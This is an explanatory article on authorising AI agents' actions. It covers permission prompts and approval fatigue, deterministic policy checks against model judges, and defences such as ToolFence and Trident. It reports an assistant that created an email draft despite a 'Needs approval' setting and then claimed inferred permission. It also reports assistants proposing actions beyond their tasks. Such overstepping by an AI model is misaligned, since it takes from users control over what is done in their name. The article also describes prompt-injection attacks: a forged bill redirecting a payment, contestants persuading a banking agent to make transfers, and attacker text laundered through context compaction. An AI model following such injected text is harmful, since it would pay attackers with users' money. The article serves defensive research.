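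People may be more careful on their own projects than the testers, who were working on projects that weren't theirs and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. But its usage data suggest that many users find the prompts tiresome. About 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

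Coding is an unusual setting. Yan studied people outside the software industry who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks it had been given. Some participants had to approve or reject every action. They approved 40% of the extra actions, although each prompt described the data, recipient or amount involved. Approval ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's trip to 88% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

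These approvals are not all mistakes. A participant may well have welcomed the call to the airport, and a user can extend the original instruction by approving a request. This explains less well why about a third agreed to let the assistant read private messages that the task did not require. However, no real accounts were involved, and people may guard their own messages more closely.

Standing rules are supposed to spare users repeated questions. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of 140. The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of extra actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people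 who decided on each action individually.

The study compares whole designs, so it cannot show what caused the difference. Some of the rules group also joined after random assignment had ended. Still, the participants decided very little in advance and usually said yes when asked later. Of the 35, 31 chose "ask" for at least three of the four categories.

### What a useful prompt would show

A prompt such as "Allow the assistant to use payments?" gives the user almost no information. Zhou and Zhang want an approval request to show the exact limits, the additional access it would grant and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. The system should also record the version the user approved, so that later checks enforce that version.

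Even a prompt with the correct payee and amount may not be enough for the three unusual bills, because each stands out only by comparison. The user needs to know that 168 euros is twice last month's amount, that no earlier payment went to this account, or that 5 of the 89 euros are a late fee. For the forged bill, a useful prompt could read: "Pay 84 euros once to the account ending in 4417. You have never paid this account. The number comes from an email." The bank can supply the payment history. Only the assistant's software has a record of where the number came from, so that line is only as reliable as that record. Yan's results give reason not to expect too much from details alone, but the study did not test prompts that compare a payment with the user's past ones.

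Asking fewer and larger questions may also help. Claude Code sometimes presents a whole plan for approval, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in them, since they may reject a plan because it is clumsy. Zhou and Zhang recommend grouping related operations into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. The assistant could then search the mailbox and check the balance without asking, and ask once about the account and the amount.

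None of this works if the software doesn't ask the user for approval. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The software had treated inferred intent as approval, and only blocking the tool altogether could prevent this.

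The five agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and a model that reviews actions with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. In October, Anthropic announced that an automated check would by default replace the approval of individual actions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

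## Model judgement and fixed rules as access checks

When an automated check replaces the user's approval, either ordinary code compares the proposed action with a written rule, or a language model reads about the action and decides whether to allow it. For the electricity bill, code might check whether the account number is in the user's list of saved payees, while a model might judge whether the payment order matches the user's instruction.

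### What a deterministic check computes

A deterministic check is a function. Given who is asking, what they are asking for and the policy that applies, ordinary code returns "allow" or "deny". Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, writes it as

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L).

T is the agent's tool call with its parameters, P is a signed "passport" that identifies the agent and lists what it may do, and Π is the policy. The function returns a decision D and a signed log entry L. With this design, the electricity payment would go through the following steps:

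1. The host pauses the call "pay 84 euros to the account ending in 4417" before it reaches the payment tool.
2. The code verifies the passport and checks that it lists payments.
3. It looks up the policy for payments and denies the call if there is none.
4. It compares the amount with the limit and the payee with the list of allowed recipients.
5. It signs a log entry and returns the decision. The payment tool runs only if the decision is "allow".

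The rules contain only comparisons and list look-ups, so every check is guaranteed to finish. The median check took 53 milliseconds.

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but this helps only if the inputs include everything that matters. A limit of 100 euros per payment does not stop ten payments of 90 euros. Uchibeke acknowledges that the published version evaluates each call separately, so small permitted payments can add up to an amount that the policy would forbid as a single payment. Adding the record of earlier payments as an input fixes this and keeps the check deterministic.

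The check should also refuse when something fails, for example when the passport has expired or the policy service is down. The rule engine in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) instead goes through its policies in order and returns "allow" if none of them applies. With that default, an agent can use a newly added payment tool before anyone has written a rule for it. The drawback of refusing by default is that the new tool stays unusable until someone writes the rule.

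Finally, it must be impossible to bypass the check. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation requires every access to every object to be checked for authority. Surapani and colleagues apply it to each tool call, so that a broad credential issued at the start of a session does not authorize every later call. The code would then make a new decision for each order, with the user's months-old consent to "make payments" as only one input.

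Uchibeke can prove the other properties from the algorithm but has to assume this one, because it depends on the agent's software calling the check. An agent that can run shell commands might write a program that contacts the bank directly, bypassing a check attached to the payment tool. *Kairos* (2026) therefore places its monitor at the edge of an isolated environment, so the agent's actions have no effect outside until the monitor releases them. Isolation alone would not stop a confused deputy, so the monitor still needs a rule for deciding what to release.

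### Proposing a request and judging it

A language model can take part in an access decision as a proposer, writing the payment order that the code then checks, or as a judge, deciding whether the order may go ahead.

When a model only proposes actions and code checks them, an attacker who deceives the model can shape the request but not alter the check. If the rule allows payments of up to 100 euros to any saved payee, a deceived model can request any payment within those limits, and the code will correctly approve it.

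A fixed rule can also depend on a model's judgement if a model supplies its inputs. A banking rule in *AGENTCAP* (2026) permits transfers for two intents, "pay_bill" and "send_payment". Code can compare these labels exactly, but if a model chooses the label after reading an email containing an attacker's text, that text can still influence the decision.

A model that judges requests is less predictable than a fixed rule. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) cites earlier experiments which found that repeated calls to a model can give different results even with settings meant to prevent this. The causes include numerical effects and the way a provider groups requests from different customers for processing. The same payment order could therefore pass on one attempt and fail on another, which helps an attacker who can try again. If a model wrongly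 approved a bad order 2% of the time, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 64% chance of at least one approval in 50 attempts.

Irrelevant wording can also affect the answer, as it did when models had to recognise fake login pages. A more serious problem is that the party seeking access often writes part of the judging model's input. Whoever forged the bill could write in it that the customer confirmed the new account by phone. A designer can withhold the email from the judging model, but the model then has less evidence about whether the payment makes sense. In *L3M* (2026), one model proposes a risky call and a second model, which has no tools, judges it. If the second model is deceived, it cannot send a payment itself, but it can still approve one.

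When a model decides what to allow, there is also no fixed policy to audit. An auditor can read a rule about saved payees and work out every payment it would allow. For a model, the auditor has only the prompt and test results, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. The model can give a reason for each decision, but it may not apply the same reason to the next one.

Mandl and colleagues accept the variation. They let the model work freely on a proposal, and a check fixed before the work begins determines whether the result takes effect. This exit check may include human approval, so it is not always pure code.

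### Models compared with smartphone users

People handle permission requests badly, which is the first argument for letting models decide them. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do this on smartphones in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*. Each of 307 participants wrote a short statement about how they feel about sharing data, then decided whether particular apps could use things such as the camera, contacts and location. Some tasks gave only the app and the permission, while others also described a situation, such as tapping a button to call a driver. Participants made 14,682 decisions across 111 tasks.

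Without a privacy statement, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of participants on 86% of the tasks, the highest of six models, and DeepSeek-V3 agreed on 75%, the lowest. Matching the majority is easier than matching each person's own decisions, because participants disagreed considerably with one another. GPT-4o agreed with individuals' decisions in 66.5% of cases, and in 70.4% when given their privacy statements. Agreement between Mistral Medium 3 and one participant was only 27%, and the lowest figure with statements was 17%. The statement raised agreement by 55 percentage points for one person and lowered it by 33 for another.

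A model that disagrees with a user about access is not always wrong. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions, with reasons, and asked whether they agreed. Participants who had initially made a different decision now agreed with the model 49% of the time. They agreed in 60% of the cases where they had allowed access and the model had refused it, but in only 27% of those where they had refused access and the model had allowed it. Because every decision came with a fluent explanation, we can't tell from these figures whether the model's judgement was better or its explanations were just persuasive.

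Six of the tasks were requests that an app had no good reason to make. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three, while the majority of participants refused four. Groschupp and colleagues explain that some models accepted a plausible justification, such as that a booking app needs the location because it is a location-based service.

The study assumes that apps do not insert instructions for the model or falsify their descriptions. Its results therefore apply to requesters who ask for too much but describe themselves honestly, not to those who try to deceive the model, such as the sender of a forged bill.

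One compromise is to let the model decide when it is confident and ask the user otherwise. Whether this works depends on the model. GPT-4o's confidence rose with the share of participants who agreed with its decision (a correlation of 0.51), but GPT-4.1's confidence had almost no correlation with that share (−0.02).

### Models reading a written policy

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested models on a task that always has a right answer, unlike many smartphone permissions. A model receives a question in English, the structure of a database, and a list of the tables and columns that the user's role may read. It should write a database query that answers the question if the role permits it, and refuse otherwise. The researchers added four roles to each of 233 databases from two existing collections, Spider and BIRD, and used ordinary code to compute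 the correct decisions.

The paper compares three designs. In the simplest, one model decides whether to allow the request and writes the query. In the second, one model writes the query and a second model call, the verifier, checks it against the policy. The third uses a model trained on examples of permitted and refused questions.

The table gives F1 scores for refusals in the two designs without extra training, when the prompt contained no worked examples. F1 combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden questions that the model refused. A perfect score is 1.

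| Model | Spider, one model | Spider, with verifier | BIRD, one model | BIRD, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

The verifier helped in all of these cases, but not always when the prompt included worked examples. With those examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's score fell when the verifier was added, from 0.832 to 0.775 on Spider and from 0.780 to 0.720 on BIRD. The trained version of Mistral 7B had the best score on Spider, 0.933, but only 0.663 on BIRD, which was not in its training data.

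In the run where its F1 was 0.877, GPT-4o-mini still allowed about 14% of the questions it should have refused. Every design did worse with longer policies, which is a problem because organisations write long policies when they want precise limits. With the verifier, GPT-4o-mini's score on BIRD dropped from 0.90 for short policies to 0.69 for long ones.

These models are small or old, and current ones would surely do better. But on this task even a perfect model could only match the code that computed the answers, which was right by definition. A database can apply the same permissions itself when a query arrives. Klisura and colleagues conclude that a system also needs checks outside the model.

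### The case for teaching models to authorise

Some researchers still want models to make the decision, because fixed rules can't take the purpose of a request into account. Suppose the user's limit for electricity payments is 100 euros and the company sends a yearly settlement of 310 euros. A fixed rule would refuse the payment, but a model that reads the mailbox could find the meter reading that explains the higher amount and allow it. Groschupp and colleagues argue more generally that access decisions depend on too many circumstances for anyone to list in advance.

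*LLMAC* (Zisad and Hasan, 2026) proposes using a single trained model to authorise access in place of several kinds of access rule. The paper tests this on a homework submission system with conditions such as "a grade requires at least two reviews". The trained model, based on Mistral 7B, made the correct decision in 98.5% of cases and gave a reason each time, while the best conventional method reached 58.5%.

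This comparison is weak evidence about rules in general. A program computed the correct decisions from seven written rules, so it would have scored 100%. The conventional methods scored badly because they could not express conditions such as the number of reviews. The test also contained only situations that the seven rules covered, although the argument for using a model is that it can handle situations nobody wrote a rule for. Zisad and Hasan leave attacks such as prompt injection to future work.

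*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out an authorization decision before it answers. The model first states which permission the request needs, then which permissions the user has, then whether they match, and finally it answers or refuses. The training data include users with the right permission, users with the wrong one and users with none.

The results are much stronger than those from prompting alone. On questions about hazardous topics, attackers tried to get an answer without the required permission by adding jailbreak instructions or rewriting the question persuasively. When the user had a permission for the wrong topic, each attack succeeded at most 0.27% of the time against each of three models. When the user had no permission, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered in up to 9.12% of cases, and the other two in at most 0.27%. The trained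 models also chose the right phone operation for authorised users about 95% of the time. All these attacks altered the user's own question, so the results do not show what would happen if the attacker's text were in a retrieved document.

The researchers also changed the written decision midway, and the model followed the altered text, so every approval became a refusal. This is good evidence that the written steps determine the answer, so the answer's safety depends on preventing an attacker from influencing them.

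The case for Chain-of-Authorization is strongest when the protected information is something the model learned in training, because there is no database query or tool call for code to intercept. A payment, however, leaves the model as a structured request, so code can compare the permission attached to the payment tool with the user's permissions exactly.

### Assuming that the attacker controls the model

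The opposing view is that security must hold even when an attacker fully controls the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) accepts that training makes attacks succeed less often, but argues that it cannot guarantee authorization when an attacker chooses the inputs. The danger arises when an agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can act on the outside world, as the household assistant does. Dantuluri and Sundi also assumed an attacker-controlled model when they built their broker.

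The disagreement is partly about how much a model's average accuracy matters when an attacker is searching for its mistakes. A model that judges requests correctly 99% of the time is excellent if its mistakes are random, but an attacker looks for wording that triggers a mistake and then reuses it. The purpose of a request is also the easiest part for a fraudster to fake. A model that allows the 310-euro settlement because of a meter reading would also allow it if the reading were invented.

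Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. At the easiest level, the policy allowed almost everything, so the model was in effect the only defence, and contestants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

The result was zero because the policy at the hardest level listed no capabilities and set a limit of $0, which blocked every transfer, including legitimate ones. Several sessions were more informative. In these, contestants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the code refused it because the amount or the recipient broke a rule. A rule that permits useful payments would have been equally unaffected by persuasion, but it would also have allowed any payment within its limits that the model was persuaded to make.

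### ToolFence

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses code for most decisions and a model for the exceptions. First, a model turns the user's request into a list of capabilities, reading only the request and the trusted tool definitions. For a payment, the capability fixes the tool, the permitted source of the payee and the amount, and the number of uses. Code then checks every call against the list. If a call needs a missing capability, a separate reviewer model can approve it, and the code adds it to the list.

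With Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0% on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Another experiment, with Llama 3.3 70B on a different benchmark, measures the contributions of the code and the models separately.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Model reviews per task |
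|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 |
| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 |
| ToolFence without checks on payees and similar values | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 |
| ToolFence without the reviewer | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 |

The model that judged every call was only slightly less secure than ToolFence, which favours model judges, but the attacks came from an existing benchmark and nobody had adapted them to deceive the judge. The judge's main disadvantage here was speed, as it doubled the running time compared with ToolFence. Checking the values mattered most for security, because without it an attacker could keep the expected payment tool and change the payee.

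The reviewer accounts for much of the usefulness, since without it the agent completed fewer tasks than with no defence at all. But Li, Cao and Xiao explain that the reviewer may approve a capability that is too broad when a malicious action looks like a necessary step. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over a long task, 29.4% of attacks on Qwen3-max still succeeded, down from 76.3%.

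The forged electricity bill could get through without the reviewer. The user's instruction relies on an email for the account number, so the capability might require the payee to come from the mailbox. The forged bill is in the mailbox, so the code would confirm that the account number came from the permitted source and allow the payment, unless the capability also specified the sender or the account.

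### When a model writes the policy that code enforces

A deterministic check can correctly enforce a policy that is itself wrong. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that this can happen in systems such as Progent, where a model writes a policy from the user's request and code applies it. They had Progent write a new policy for each request because the agent then completed 68% of later tasks, compared with 12% under a policy fixed at the start.

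The problem arises when a long conversation approaches the limit of the model's context and the host has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex put the summary where a user message would go, and did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded. The model that writes the policy then treats the whole summary as the user's own words, including anything that came from a stranger.

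In one test, the user had stated the payee for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different account as plain information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The new policy permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Policies that came from the user's own messages never permitted this payment.

The remedy is to mark each user message cryptographically when it arrives and pass only the marked messages, unchanged, to the policy writer. The agent itself can still read the summary. With this change, no attack succeeded in 40 test runs.

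It does not help when the user leaves a detail to a document, as with the electricity bill. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any check that reads text without knowing who wrote it:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

Here p_L is the probability that the resulting policy permits payment to the account in a genuine record, and p_A is the same probability for a forged one. TV is again the total variation distance, now between genuine and forged text. If the attacker copies the format of real bills so well that TV is 0, the policy permits payment to the forged account as often as to a real one. A better model does not change this, so something other than the text has to establish where the bill came from.

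### Letting a model narrow a permission

A model cannot add the attacker's account to a policy if it has no power to add anything. Let G be the set of actions that a person has permitted in advance, and N the set that a model considers necessary for the present task. Code allows a call only if it belongs to both sets:

allowed = G ∩ N ⊆ G.

If an attacker controls the model completely, N may contain every possible action, and the agent can do whatever G permits. The standing permission therefore sets the limit in the worst case, though the agent can do much less when the model works properly.

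Zhu and Wang's intent certificate has this form. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) applies the same principle to rules written for a particular agent. Those rules can shorten a list of resources or lower a cap, but only the owner's policy can make an action permissible. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), Progent also applies verified narrowing automatically and requires approval for an expansion. The approval requirement protects the user only if someone considers the request, and in Progent's own evaluation, every update is approved by default.

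*Trident* (2026) develops the idea in the most detail, using three models with separate inputs. In its running example, a company employee asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay the invoice.

1. An administrator has written the outer limits in advance. The agent may pay at most $5,000 to one of three vendors on file.
2. A policy model reads the employee's request but not the email. It selects a payment rule from the administrator's library and may lower the cap. It cannot write a rule or widen one.
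3. A planning model chooses the actions without reading the email's text. It can put fixed-form questions to a third model, such as which of the three vendors sent the invoice.
4. The third model reads the email and has no permissions. It answers the question, and the amount stays sealed, so the planning model can pass it on without reading it.
5. Code takes the account number from the vendor's record and checks the payment.

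If the email contains new bank details, a payment to that account fails because the account number does not come from a vendor record. Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model, on a new benchmark of 45 tasks that require an agent to act on what it reads. With a person available to approve exceptions, no tested attack succeeded. The researchers avoided the newest models, which resist most of the benchmark attacks without any defence.

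The attacker can still influence the payment within the limits. The email supplies the amount, so an invoice altered from $900 to $4,900 passes. The email can also point to the wrong one of the three vendors. Trident limits the information that reaches the planning model from untrusted text by counting bits. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among three vendors counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A total budget of b bits limits the attacker to at most 2^b different courses of action. Sealed values don't count toward the budget, so payments of $900 and $4,900 are the same course of action for this purpose. In the main experiments, the budgets were so large that they never took effect.

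For a household, the standing permission might cover three saved payees, up to 100 euros a month each. This blocks the forged bill's new account number but, as with any list of saved payees, an email could still raise the amount or lead the assistant to pay the landlord. Narrowing the permission to the electricity company would rule out the landlord. But an attacker who can influence how the permission is narrowed can make it too strict, so that the real bill goes unpaid.

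The standing permission can also go out of date. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found many mechanisms in the literature for granting and checking permissions but almost none for letting them lapse. If the user moves house and changes supplier, the old supplier may stay on the list for years.

The new supplier is not on the list. Trident's code denies payments outside the administrator's limits without asking the user, which suits a company with a purchasing department better than a household that has just moved.
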